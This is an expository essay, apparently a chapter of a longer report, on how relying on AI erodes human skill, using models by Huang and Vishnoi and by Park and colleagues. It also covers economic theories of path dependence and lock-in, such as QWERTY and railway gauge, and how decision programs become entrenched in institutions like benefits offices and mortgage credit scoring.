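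The case covers only one firm, and nobody had tested its accountants before the software arrived, so the size of the loss is unknown. Still, it shows how an exit cost can stay hidden. A manager can look up the price of a replacement system, but she can't easily put a price on the loss of skills that she believes her staff still have.

### Practice and handover in two equations

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a circle in which reliance weakens skill and weaker skill deepens reliance. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar circle with two equations, in which skill and reliance affect each other. Oberman's equation, in which reliance builds up through use, had no term for skill.

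The model has three main quantities, all between 0 and 1. A person's skill, *s*, is how well she does a task alone. The handover share, *p*, is the fraction of her tasks that she gives to the machine. The machine's own skill, *m*, stays fixed. The first equation describes how her skill changes:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

She gains skill by doing tasks herself and loses it by handing them over. The learning term, (1 − p)(1 − s), is the share of tasks she does herself times the skill she still lacks. It includes the skill she lacks because she learns from her mistakes, and a beginner makes more of them. The forgetting term, Δps, grows with the share of tasks she hands over and with her current skill. Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and makes it change more slowly near either limit.

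The second equation describes how her handover changes:

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − m)²]

Here (1 − s)² measures how far her own work falls short of perfect, and (1 − m)² does the same for the machine. She hands over more work when the machine outperforms her and takes work back when she outperforms it. κ (kappa) sets how quickly she responds.

Suppose a rule fixes her handover, so that only the first equation matters. As her skill rises, learning slows down and forgetting speeds up. They balance at exactly one level:

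s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Huang and Vishnoi's default Δ of 2, someone who always hands over 30 per cent of her tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54, and someone who always hands over 50 per cent ends up with 0.33. Whether she starts as a novice or an expert does not affect her final skill, and handing over slightly more of her tasks lowers it only slightly.

When her handover responds to results, skill and handover both stay constant at only one point besides the corners, where each is 0 or 1. Her handover is steady when she and the machine are equally good, so *s* must equal *m*. Substituting *m* for *s* in the balance of learning and forgetting gives a handover of p = (1 − m)/(1 − m + Δm). With the default machine skill of 0.5, this dividing point lies at skill 0.5 and handover 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.

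A person whose skill is at 0.5 doesn't stay there for long. If her skill slips a little lower, the machine does better than she does, so she hands over more work, practises less and slips further. If her skill rises slightly above 0.5, she takes work back, practises more and keeps improving. Eventually she either loses all her skill and hands over everything, or reaches full skill and hands over nothing.

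A boundary through the dividing point separates the starting positions that lead to each outcome. It rises from the corner with no skill and no handover to the corner with full skill and full handover. People who start below it end up skilled, and people who start above it lose their skill. Because the boundary slopes upwards, an expert can start by handing over more than a beginner can and still end up skilled.

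Two trainees both start with a skill of 0.4, with κ at its default of 3. One begins by handing over 20 per cent of her tasks to the machine and the other 30 per cent. At first both improve, and both hand over more because the machine is still better than they are. The first trainee's handover peaks at about 25 per cent, then her skill passes the machine's and she starts taking work back. The second trainee reaches a skill of only about 0.43 before forgetting overtakes learning, and her skill then falls towards zero. If a rule had kept her handover at 30 per cent throughout, she would have finished with a skill of 0.54.

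A better machine makes this worse. If *m* rises to 0.8, the dividing point moves to skill 0.8 and handover 0.2/1.8, or 1/9. A person with a skill of 0.7 was taking work back from the old machine because she was better than it, but she hands more work to the new one because it is better than she is. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary never rises anywhere as the machine improves, and that for anyone who starts with some handover and less than perfect skill, a good enough machine would put her on the side where skill is lost. In their simulations, the damage can also stay hidden for longer with a better machine, because a person working alone would need more time to catch up with the machine.

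The long-run losses depend on the model's optimistic assumption that unaided practice eventually makes everyone perfect. A person working alone therefore overtakes any imperfect machine, so handing work over always leaves her worse off in the end. Real people's skill levels off before perfection. If hers would have levelled off at 0.7, her shortfall on the squared measure would be 0.09, compared with 0.04 if she handed all her work to a machine with skill 0.8. She would lose her skill but still produce better work for as long as the machine kept running.

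Total loss of skill is also a simplification. In one variant, Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from reading the machine's output. If that learning is half as strong as forgetting, a person who hands everything to a machine with skill 0.8 keeps a skill of about 0.27. This variant still has two outcomes, as do the others they tried, though for several of those they have only simulations and no proof.

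Nobody has yet fitted the model to data from real people. The only data in the paper are invented numbers that show how a fit would work, as Huang and Vishnoi acknowledge. They also say what would be evidence against the model, for example if people with the same initial skill later performed equally well regardless of how much they had relied on the machine early on. Testing this would require giving people randomly chosen tasks to do without the machine, because the tasks they choose to do alone may be the easy ones.

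### A claimed tipping point

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make bolder claims with a similar model. They take their title from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the populations of both predators and prey. In their version, the enrichment is a better machine. With the same letters as before, their equation for skill is:

rate of change of s = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − βsp

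Here α (alpha) is the speed of learning, β (beta) is the speed of forgetting, and ε (epsilon) is a small allowance that lets people relearn a skill from nothing. Handover again rises when the machine is better than the person. It also rises when other people hand over more, a kind of feedback economists call increasing returns.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with machines of different skill levels. The people's average skill stayed above 0.80 when the machine's skill was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 with a machine at 0.85 and to 0.16 with one at 0.90. They place a critical threshold near 0.85, where human skill falls most steeply, and infer that a modest improvement in AI could make human skill collapse suddenly.

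The threshold depends on where people start. Everyone in the simulation started with a skill of about 0.8 and a handover of about 0.1, so a machine above 0.8 was better than the typical person from the outset. In another run of the equations, described in the paper's supplement, people started with a skill of 0.95 and almost no handover, and their skill stayed near 1 for every machine short of perfect. Park and colleagues explain the earlier collapse by random shocks that push people across the boundary. They found a threshold between about 0.82 and 0.93 when they varied the speeds of learning and forgetting, social pressure and other settings, but they did not vary the starting skill in that check. Huang and Vishnoi's model has no single threshold, because the same machine can leave one person skilled and another helpless.

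Park and colleagues place real systems on their scale by dividing an AI's exam scores by those of human experts. The ratio is 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, which would mean AI has been past the threshold for more than three years. But an exam ratio is a poor guide to how much of a job a machine can do, and the paper has no measurements of professional skill collapsing since then.

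Park and colleagues take their evidence on the speed of forgetting from mathematics lessons, colonoscopy, satellite navigation and flying. For each field, they took one reported decline and one length of time, and calculated the value of β that links them. For colonoscopy they used the Polish study's 21 per cent relative fall over 12 weeks, which gives a β of 0.02 a week. A curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point, so the match is no evidence for the model, as the researchers acknowledge. They also held handover constant in the calculation, which leaves out the feedback that is supposed to cause the collapse.

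Some of the four declines that Park and colleagues report are not really measurements of lost skill. The 30 per cent figure for navigation is their reading of a correlation between satellite navigation use and spatial memory, which does not show how much anyone has lost. For flying, they treat the failure of 38 per cent of pilots on certain simulator tasks as a 38 per cent loss of ability. If many pilots had been only just good enough to pass, a slight decline could have caused the same number to fail.

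In the mathematics lessons, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on unaided exams than students without it. They may have learned less without forgetting anything. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the deficit. This fits Park and colleagues' view that practice is the deciding factor, but it would also fit almost any other theory of learning.

Their main empirical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. They had no data on how much schoolwork students handed to machines, so they used each country's rate of internet adoption instead. But students might use the internet to copy answers, watch lessons or play games. Nearly all of the period was also before chatbots could do homework.

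The high percentage is less impressive than it looks, because countries that scored well in 2003 mostly still scored well later. Fitting a separate straight line to each country accounts for 98.1 per cent. Park and colleagues prefer their model because it has three adjustable numbers, compared with 30 for the straight lines. But the count of three apparently leaves out the starting level that their equation needs for each country. They accept that the scores can't establish cause, and they say the threshold is hypothetical and has not been observed.

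The paper's most quoted prediction is that, with a machine at 0.90, people required to do 20 per cent of their tasks unaided end up with 92 per cent more skill than people under no such rule. Both groups start at about 0.8, and skill falls to 0.305 with the rule and 0.159 without it. Even with 40 per cent practice, it ends at only 0.53. Taken at face value, the simulation suggests that one day a week without AI would slow the loss but not prevent most of it, which makes the case for practice requirements weaker than the 92 per cent figure implies.

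### How long relearning takes

Park and colleagues also claim that the loss is practically irreversible, and that a society that handed over its work to the machine for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They estimate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 units of time to regain a skill of 0.5, even with the machine gone.

The paper's own equation gives a much shorter time than the estimate of 2,000. At the baseline settings (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01), skill rises from 0 to 0.5 in about 92 units. Progress is very slow at first, but each gain makes the next one easier, and that estimate seems to come from applying the initial rate throughout. Elsewhere, the paper reports a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε, which matches a starting skill of 0.01.

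In this model, relearning is no slower than forgetting. At the baseline β of 0.03, a skill of 0.8 takes about 146 units to fall to 0.01 under complete handover, and about 105 to return to 0.8 under full practice. People fail to recover because they keep handing over the work. If they hand over all of it, the learning term is zero and recovery never begins.

Recovery also takes longer when less of the skill has survived. Park and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.25 for individuals, who usually remember something of what they once knew, and 0.01 for an institution that has lost a skill altogether. Recovery takes 28 units for the individual and 77.8 for the institution. These figures rest on assumptions, but the difference matters in practice. A caseworker who has not decided an application for three years can look at old files and ask a colleague, but an office whose last experienced caseworker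 has retired, and whose manual describes only the program's screens, has to work out again how to do the job.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person who has lost skill may not recover it by returning to her old level of handover. With the default machine, someone whose skill is 0.5 recovers if she keeps her handover below 1/3, but if she waits until her skill has fallen to 0.4, she must keep it below about 0.24. The longer she waits, the more work she must take back at once, and the less skilled she will be at doing it.

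### Skills that nobody misses

People have always given up skills when something better came along, and most of the time they were right to. For example, keyhole surgery (laparoscopy), in which surgeons work through small cuts with the help of a camera, replaced open surgery as the usual way to remove a gallbladder. Many younger surgeons have done few of the open operations their teachers did every week. But patients have smaller wounds and go home sooner, and hardly anyone would give that up to keep surgeons practised at the older method.

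A similar rough calculation is possible for colonoscopy. Suppose the software raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points when it is on, about what one trial cited by Sánchez found. Suppose also that relying on it lowers doctors' detection rate by 6 points when it is off, the worst case the Polish figures suggest. Patients as a group then benefit as long as the software is on in more than 40 per cent of examinations. A clinic that uses it almost every time could still find more adenomas despite the deskilling.

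The objection holds if the old skill is no longer needed, but gallbladder surgeons still need to be able to perform open surgery. They switch to it when bleeding, scarring or severe inflammation makes the keyhole method unsafe. These cases are among the most difficult, and they now fall to surgeons who have had little practice on the easy ones, which is the problem Bainbridge described. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a laparoscopic surgeon has exchanged one demanding skill for another and still does the operation herself.

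Whether people make a similar exchange with AI depends on what they do with the time it frees. To explore this, Park and colleagues added a second skill to their model. When the machine could do only one of the two tasks, people who put all their spare time into the other ended up slightly more capable overall, but when it could do both, both skills collapsed. The same reasoning explains why calculators did little damage, because they took over arithmetic and left the rest of mathematics to people. The model's result follows from its assumptions, but it shows that the reassurance that people will move on to higher things depends on the machine not taking over all of those too.

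A person may also need the old skill to tell when the machine is wrong. In the earlier example, a caseworker raised the benefits program's correct decisions from 900 to 930 by overruling it 50 times and being right in 40 of those cases. If she gets out of practice and is right in only 20 of the 50, the total falls to 890. The office would then get more decisions right by stopping her from overruling the program, but it would have no one left who could notice if the program got worse.

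## Why early technical choices become hard to undo

A benefits office that has lost its experienced caseworkers would struggle to go back to human decisions even if no other office had automated its own. Economists have studied another obstacle, which comes from other people's choices. Some options have *increasing returns*, meaning they become more attractive as more people adopt them. An early lead can then grow into *lock-in*, where leaving the popular option costs more than any single user will pay, even if a better one exists.

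### Three conditions on a railway

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David wanted to explain why computers still had a typewriter keyboard from the 1870s. He named three conditions that together hold an old choice in place: the parts of a system have to fit together, users gain from choosing what others choose, and they can't recover what they have already invested. Douglas Puffert's encyclopedia article on path dependence applies the same conditions to railway gauge, the distance between the two rails.

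More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. It comes from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. He kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Most engineers since then have thought Stephenson's gauge too narrow.

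A railway's wheels must match its track. Because carriages and rails wear out at different times, the company replaces each with something that fits the rest. As a result, the gauge of the 1830s is still in use even though none of the equipment from that decade is.

Railways benefit from sharing a gauge, the distance between the rails, because trains can then run from one company's line onto another's. So new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred a different one. A company that later changes gauge can't recover its investment in the old one, because track and rolling stock of one gauge are of little use on another. Spain's broad gauge has grown more burdensome as its economy has integrated with the rest of Europe's, but the estimated cost of 5 billion dollars has deterred the country from converting.

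Durable equipment alone would delay a change only until the equipment wore out. The delay lasts longer when a system's parts must fit together and its users benefit from matching their neighbours. A railway, for example, can't change gauge bit by bit, because the new parts wouldn't fit the old ones, and it has little reason to change all at once unless its neighbours do the same.

Railways have sometimes paid to abandon an early choice of track gauge. North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s, but companies converted quickly once long-distance traffic grew. Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its own gauge in 1892. Still, wherever railways have settled on a single gauge, it has been one of the earliest.

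### Arthur's race between two technologies

W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) shows mathematically how one option can take a whole market even when everyone chooses sensibly. In his model, many firms each replace an outdated machine with one of two new technologies, A or B. Each firm chooses once, when its old machine wears out, and keeps the version it bought. Half the firms prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so each becomes more attractive to the next firm as more firms choose it. Nobody owns either technology, so no supplier can cut its price to attract customers.

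An observer knows all the payoffs but not when each machine will wear out, so to him the next firm to choose is equally likely to be of either kind.

Suppose that a firm's natural preference is worth 1.05 and that each earlier adopter adds 0.1. If *a* firms have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, the payoffs might be:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that prefers A | 11.05 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |
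| Firm that prefers B | 10 + 0.1*a* | 11.05 + 0.1*b* |

At first, every firm takes the technology it prefers. A's lead, *a* − *b*, rises by one when a firm that prefers A arrives and falls by one when a firm that prefers B arrives. Mathematicians call this movement a *random walk*.

A firm that prefers B gives up 1.05 by taking A, but gains 0.1 for every firm by which A leads. It still takes B when A leads by 10, because it would gain only 1.00 by switching, but it takes A when the lead reaches 11 and the gain is 1.10. From then on both kinds of firm choose A, so its lead only grows. The same happens with B when B leads by 11. These two points are called *absorbing barriers* because a walk that reaches one can't return. In general, firms abandon their preference once the other technology's lead exceeds the value of that preference divided by the gain per adopter, which here is 1.05 / 0.1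 = 10.5.

The market locks in after 121 adopters on average. If the lead is *d*, the next firm makes it either *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, and the average of the squares of those two numbers is *d*² + 1. The square of the lead therefore grows by 1 per firm on average, from 0 at the start to 121 when the lead reaches 11 in either direction. Some markets would lock in sooner, but only one in 1,024 would do so after the first 11 adopters.

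The result depends on the order in which firms arrive. If 11 firms that prefer A arrive before 11 that prefer B, all 22 take A, and if the order is reversed, all 22 take B. If the two kinds alternate, each firm takes its favourite and neither technology shuts out the other.

In this model, the first choices matter no more than later ones made before the market reaches a barrier, and choices made after that don't affect which technology wins. A's chance of taking the market rises evenly from 0, when B leads by 11, to 1, when A leads by 11, so each new adopter shifts it by 1/22, or about 4.5 percentage points. If the race is still open when the fiftieth firm chooses, that firm changes A's chance as much as the first one did.

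An early lead does not last when popularity makes an option less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams. In such a market, firms that prefer technology A switch to B once A gets too far ahead, so the lead shrinks. The two technologies each end up with about half the market, whatever order the firms arrive in.

### The price of acting late

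Suppose A has just reached a lead of 11. The next firm that prefers B would get 0.05 more from A than from B, so a government could get it to choose B with any subsidy above 0.05. After another hundred firms adopt A, the lead is 111, and the same kind of firm would need a subsidy above 10.05.

A single subsidy would achieve little in either case. If one firm accepts it at a lead of 11, the lead falls to 10, and B's chance of taking the market is still only 1 in 22. To eliminate the lead, the government would have to pay every reluctant firm of both kinds until the two technologies were level. That would cost about 9 on average from a lead of 11, and about 624 from a lead of 111.

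The case for acting early rests mainly on these sums. If a government has a clear favourite among competing technologies, Arthur advises it to support that technology at the outset, while a small push can still change the result. But he warns that a technology's eventual payoff may be hard to know, and that exploring many untried technologies is expensive. He also doubts that a government could use subsidies to keep two rivals in balance, because a small subsidy would not help the weaker one and a large subsidy would drive out the stronger.

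Arthur describes four properties of markets with increasing returns, one of which is that they can be inefficient. With the payoffs above, neither technology is better for firms as a whole, but suppose the firms that prefer B preferred it by 2.05 instead of 1.05. B would then be better overall. A would need a lead of 21 to lock the market in, while B would need only 11, but A would still take the market 11 times in 32, or about a third of the time.

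The outcome is also inflexible, since a small tax or subsidy has no effect once the leading technology's advantage exceeds it. It is unpredictable, because an observer who knows every preference and payoff can tell that one technology will take the whole market, but not which. And it depends on small events, which Arthur defines as those too minor for the observer to know about. He imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. A dog running into the road might help settle which side everyone ends up using.

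### Which mistakes count as failures

Arthur's most discussed example of inefficiency comes from a later version of his argument. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave all adopters the same preferences but let technology B improve faster than A:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
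| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses technology A because it returns 10, while B returns 4. That choice makes A even more attractive, so everyone else chooses it too. After 90 adopters, A returns 19, but B would have returned 31 if they had all chosen it instead.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis asked what the people in this example are assumed to know. If they can see the whole table and their payoffs depend on the final number of users, they will all expect B to do better and choose it. If later adopters get the higher payoffs, as Arthur intended, nobody who understands the table would want to be the first to adopt either technology. People get locked into the worse technology only if they know nothing beyond the payoff offered to the next adopter.

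Even then, someone who knows more could make money by steering adopters away from A. If we read the table in blocks of ten, a company that owned B would have to pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, 90 in total, to match what A offers. After that, B is at least as good as an untried A, and the company can recover its money from later customers, who get up to 21 more from B. Liebowitz and Margolis point to landowners who offer low rents to the first firms in a new district for the same reason. Arthur had excluded this remedy by assuming that nobody owned the technologies.

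The plan would be this cheap only if the company acted early. By the same method, drawing people to B after 90 of them had taken A would cost 450. So according to this criticism, early action does cost less, but private owners may take it without government help.

Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees. In the first degree, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when someone parts his hair on the left and keeps doing so for life. In the second degree, people make the best choice they can with what they know, and later discover that another would have been better. In the third degree, a better option was available, people knew or could have known it was better, and they could have secured it at a cost lower than the benefit.

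They count only the third degree as a market failure, so a choice's persistence doesn't by itself show that the market failed. A policy of choosing early could prevent such failures, but not mistakes nobody could have foreseen.

### The keyboard and the video recorder

David's account of QWERTY, the keyboard layout named for its first six letters, became the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years in the late 1860s and early 1870s improving a typewriter whose metal typebars tended to jam. He rearranged the keys to reduce jamming, and the gun maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873.

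In 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival typewriters had no typebars to jam, and their makers used an "Ideal" layout, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. When touch typing began in the late 1880s, teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

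David also claimed that competition had led the industry to standardise on the wrong system. August Dvorak and a colleague had patented a different layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He suggested that private employers had not followed the Navy because a trained typist could take her new skill to another firm. But if retraining paid for itself that quickly, a firm would have made a profit even if she left after a month.

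Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reported "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy's test favoured Dvorak's layout because it compared dissimilar groups of typists and measured their progress in different ways. A more careful test by a US government agency in 1956 found that QWERTY typists did about as well as Dvorak typists or better. Liebowitz and Margolis used other studies to put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Puffert cites an estimate of about 10 per cent by Donald Norman, an expert on design and ergonomics. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

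Puffert observes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing schools helped QWERTY spread. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but did not show that any had done so when it mattered. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that an early choice can outlast the reason for it, though not that the result was a costly mistake.

Liebowitz and Margolis found few technical differences between the Betamax and VHS video recording systems apart from the size of the cassette. Sony chose a small cassette for Betamax so that it was easy to carry, while the larger VHS cassette held more tape and could record for longer at any given picture quality. This challenges the usual story that Betamax was the better system but lost because video shops stocked more films for whichever system had more users.

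Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Sony's early lead did little to protect it against a product that suited buyers better.

Increasing returns still played a part later. Puffert cites 1992 research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, which found that the market for rented films appeared only after VHS was well ahead. The rental market therefore explains why Sony eventually gave up on Betamax, but not how VHS took the lead. Manufacturers and shops had also backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard.

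### David's reply

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) objected that Liebowitz and Margolis had treated path dependence as a claim about inefficiency rather than about how change happens. To him, a process is path dependent if it can settle into more than one lasting state and its history determines which. That state may be the best one available, no worse than the others, or one that everybody regrets. Lock-in means only that the process can't leave that state without an outside shock. On this definition, Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence are beside the point, because they sort outcomes by efficiency and don't separate processes that depend on history from those that don't.

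David also thought the third degree was almost empty by definition. It describes people who know of a better arrangement and would gain from switching, even after paying all the costs. Sensible people wouldn't stay in that position for long, so failing to find examples proves little.

David's strongest point is that the cost of switching systems exists only because of the earlier choice. Suppose a better system would be worth 80 to its users but would cost 100 to switch to. Liebowitz and Margolis would call it efficient to stay with the old system, and as advice to today's users that is right. But those users are still 80 worse off than if their predecessors had chosen the better one. David adds that people spend a great deal on patching old systems, such as the software that stored years as two digits and had to be fixed before 2000. Economists usually count such spending as productive investment,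 though some of it is a delayed cost of earlier haste.

Britain's small coal wagons show why it matters who can pay for a remedy. Puffert reports the economic historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them or compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised the coal and railway industries after the Second World War.

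No private company could have made that change at a profit, but the state could have changed the rules that made it unprofitable. Scott did not work out what changing the rules would have cost, so the case may still fall short of the third degree. Other researchers have defended the small wagons as convenient for deliveries. But if Scott's figures are roughly right, a lot of waste can persist without meeting Liebowitz and Margolis's test.

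David thought governments should more often delay a commitment until people know more about its consequences, rather than pick winners early. This is compatible with Arthur's calculations. In the worked example, a government that didn't know which technology was better could make small payments to firms near the barrier to keep the technologies competing a little longer. These payments would cost little for the same reason that early steering does.

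### Increasing returns without path dependence

Scott Page (2005) argues in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* that neither increasing returns nor path dependence implies the other. Writers on this subject often treat the two as the same thing.

In one version of Arthur's model, increasing returns occur without path dependence. If every firm prefers technology A to technology B and both improve at the same rate, the first firm adopts A and so does every firm after it. Returns increase with each adoption, but the order in which firms arrive makes no difference, and the result is predictable from the start.

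Path dependence can also arise without increasing returns, when one choice leaves no room for another. Suppose a town has one empty plot and could use either a school or a clinic. Whichever it builds first will stand there for decades, even though neither gets better as other towns build more of them. Page argues that limits of space, money or time often cause path dependence that people wrongly attribute to increasing returns. His example is American health insurance. During the Second World War the government capped wages but not benefits, so employers competed for workers by offering health cover. Other firms then grew up to serve employers' plans rather than individuals, which made it harder for individual insurance to develop. On a tight budget, a decision program could become hard to remove in a similar way, if paying for it leaves no money for caseworkers.

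Page also separates history's effect on the next step from its effect on the final result. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, for example, each month's skill depends on the previous month's, but a fixed handover leads to the same final skill from any starting point. Evidence that last year's decisions influenced this year's therefore doesn't show that last year's decisions will still matter in twenty years.

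### Which conditions hold for decision programs

David and Arthur developed their ideas from keyboards, cars and railways, and the conditions they identified apply to decision programs to varying degrees. The need for parts to work together clearly applies. A benefits program reads data from the office's forms and sends its results to a payment system, so a replacement must work with both. But programmers can often write a converter between formats, which is much cheaper than re-laying railway track.

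Gains from common use vary more. A railway loses traffic if its neighbours have a different gauge, but it may not matter to a city benefits office which program the next city uses. The gains are larger when organisations rely on one another's results, as lenders do with credit scores. They may also be larger if the supplier uses each customer's data to improve the program. But those improvements can run out, and Arthur found that rival technologies can share a market once the gains from further adoption level off. Rivals can also share a market when users differ. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s partly because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton.

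Arthur's assumption that buyers keep the version they bought doesn't fit software, because suppliers send updates to existing customers. An office that buys a program today therefore has reason to care how many others will buy it later. Arthur noted in 1989 that lock-in can get worse when buyers choose a program simply because they expect it to become the standard.

The condition that seems to fit software least well is that users can't recover their investment. A supplier can copy a program at almost no cost, and an office that rents one has no track to replace, as a railway would. Puffert also cites later work by Liebowitz and Margolis on cases in which better software took over a market without difficulty. Yet in 1983 Arthur gave the programming language FORTRAN, which dates from the 1950s, as an example of lock-in. Users had adapted to it, even though anyone could copy a newer language.

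Typewriters became cheap to convert to a new keyboard layout, but typists were still expensive to retrain. By 1985 the Apple IIc had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to a version of Dvorak's layout at no cost, but David doubted that many people would use it. In a benefits office, too, most of the cost of changing programs probably comes from retraining staff, rewriting forms and moving old records rather than from changing the code.

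Cheap software makes it easier to replace one program with another, but not to give decisions back to people. It may even make that less likely, because an office unhappy with its program can buy a better one instead of hiring caseworkers. Railways have replaced every locomotive and rail of the 1830s but kept the gauge. An office could likewise replace its program several times without a caseworker ever deciding an application again.

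## How decision systems take hold in institutions and how some were withdrawn

In Arthur's model, a technology becomes hard to leave because other people have adopted it. A single organisation can also make a program hard to remove by adapting its work to it. This process is called *entrenchment*: staff, contracts, data, law and habits adjust to a system and make it harder to remove. It can happen without anyone intending it, because most of the adjustments are sensible ways to get more out of something the organisation has already paid for.

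### How an office grows around its program

When the hypothetical benefits office, now down to four caseworkers, hires again, it advertises for experience with case-management software instead of knowledge of benefits law. Training takes two weeks instead of three months because new staff only have to learn the screens. Unlike the accountants who forgot how to do fixed-asset accounts, these recruits never learned to do the work without the software.

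When an office adopts a decision program, its records change too. Caseworkers used to write a paragraph explaining each decision, which could include details such as a telephone call from a landlord. The program needs only a few coded fields, so the office drops the paragraph. After six years, the files no longer contain enough information for anyone to decide a case by hand.

The files also can't be used to judge whether the program decides well. That would require comparing its answers with those of caseworkers who hadn't seen them, but the program made or influenced every decision in the recent files. A rival supplier who trained a new program on those files would largely be teaching it to copy the old one.

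Meanwhile, other systems begin to depend on the score. The housing department, for example, uses it to rank urgent cases. Suppose twelve systems use the score, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being ready for a replacement on the planned date. If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all twelve are ready is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28 per cent.

The British government has struggled to replace the Police National Computer, which dates from 1974 and holds criminal records. According to Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système*, the government meant to replace it by 2020. Its successor already answers queries about people, vehicles and property, but the government is still paying for both. It can't switch off the old system until every organisation and connected system has moved and the police confirm that they can do without it. The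 government expects to switch it off between late 2027 and early 2028.

Institutions also start to write the program into their rules. The city's fraud policy might require caseworkers to send any application scoring above 70 to an investigator. That threshold is meaningful only on this program's scale, so a new program requires a new policy. The rule also changes what counts as a mistake, since a caseworker who refers an honest applicant with a score of 75 has done her job correctly.

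By this point it is hard to say who should answer for a wrong refusal, because the caseworker followed the policy, the manager bought a program that the ministry had approved, the supplier built what the contract specified, and the ministry relied on the supplier's tests. This division of responsibility also makes the program less likely to be removed, because its failures are seen mostly by people with no power to stop it.

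### Technological momentum

The American historian Thomas P. Hughes called the growing force of an established system *technological momentum*. In a 1969 article he described how German chemists learned to combine hydrogen with other substances under high pressure, and used the method to make ammonia, then methanol, and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s the chemical company IG Farben had committed so much plant and expertise to synthetic petrol that it needed a guaranteed market, which it secured through an agreement with Hitler's government.

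Hughes was trying to settle an argument between technological determinists, who hold that technology changes society irreversibly, and social determinists, who hold that society decides how it uses technology. He thought each side was right about a different stage in a system's life. Society shapes a young system, because few people and little money depend on it. As the system matures, engineers, investors, regulators and customers arrange their affairs around it, and it increasingly shapes society.

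A system with momentum can be stopped, but stopping it takes more force the larger it has grown. The theory's weakness is that it invites circular reasoning. If the only evidence of a system's momentum is that it survived, momentum can't explain the survival. An auditor of the benefits office could avoid this by measuring entrenchment in advance. She could count the staff who can still decide an application unaided, the other systems that use the score and the rules that refer to it, then check whether those counts predict how hard the program is to remove.

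Nobody seems to have studied how decision systems take hold or are withdrawn across many organisations. The evidence is mostly individual cases. Four that cover a wide range are a credit score and an accounting system that are still in use, and a debt scheme and a grading algorithm that governments withdrew.

### The old credit score in American mortgages

A credit score predicts how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on their borrowing record. American lenders sell many of their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, so they must follow the companies' rules about borrowers. For decades, those rules required a score from one model, Classic FICO, for every borrower who had one.

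Newer models do this better, according to *Credit Scores* (2026), a page by FHFA, the federal agency that regulates the two companies. They can include, among other things, whether someone has paid her rent on time. A 2018 law required the agency to set up a process for approving such models. In October 2022 the agency approved two, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, and planned to require both on every loan.

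Lenders were to start using the new credit-scoring models in the last quarter of 2025. In January 2025, after complaints and comments from the industry, the agency postponed the change without setting a new date. Six months later it decided to let lenders choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO for the time being. MBA NewsLink's *Breaking Advocacy Update* reported that the first stage, announced in April 2026, was open to only 21 lenders. All approved lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 from 9 September 2026, more than eight years after the law and nearly four after the agency approved the model.

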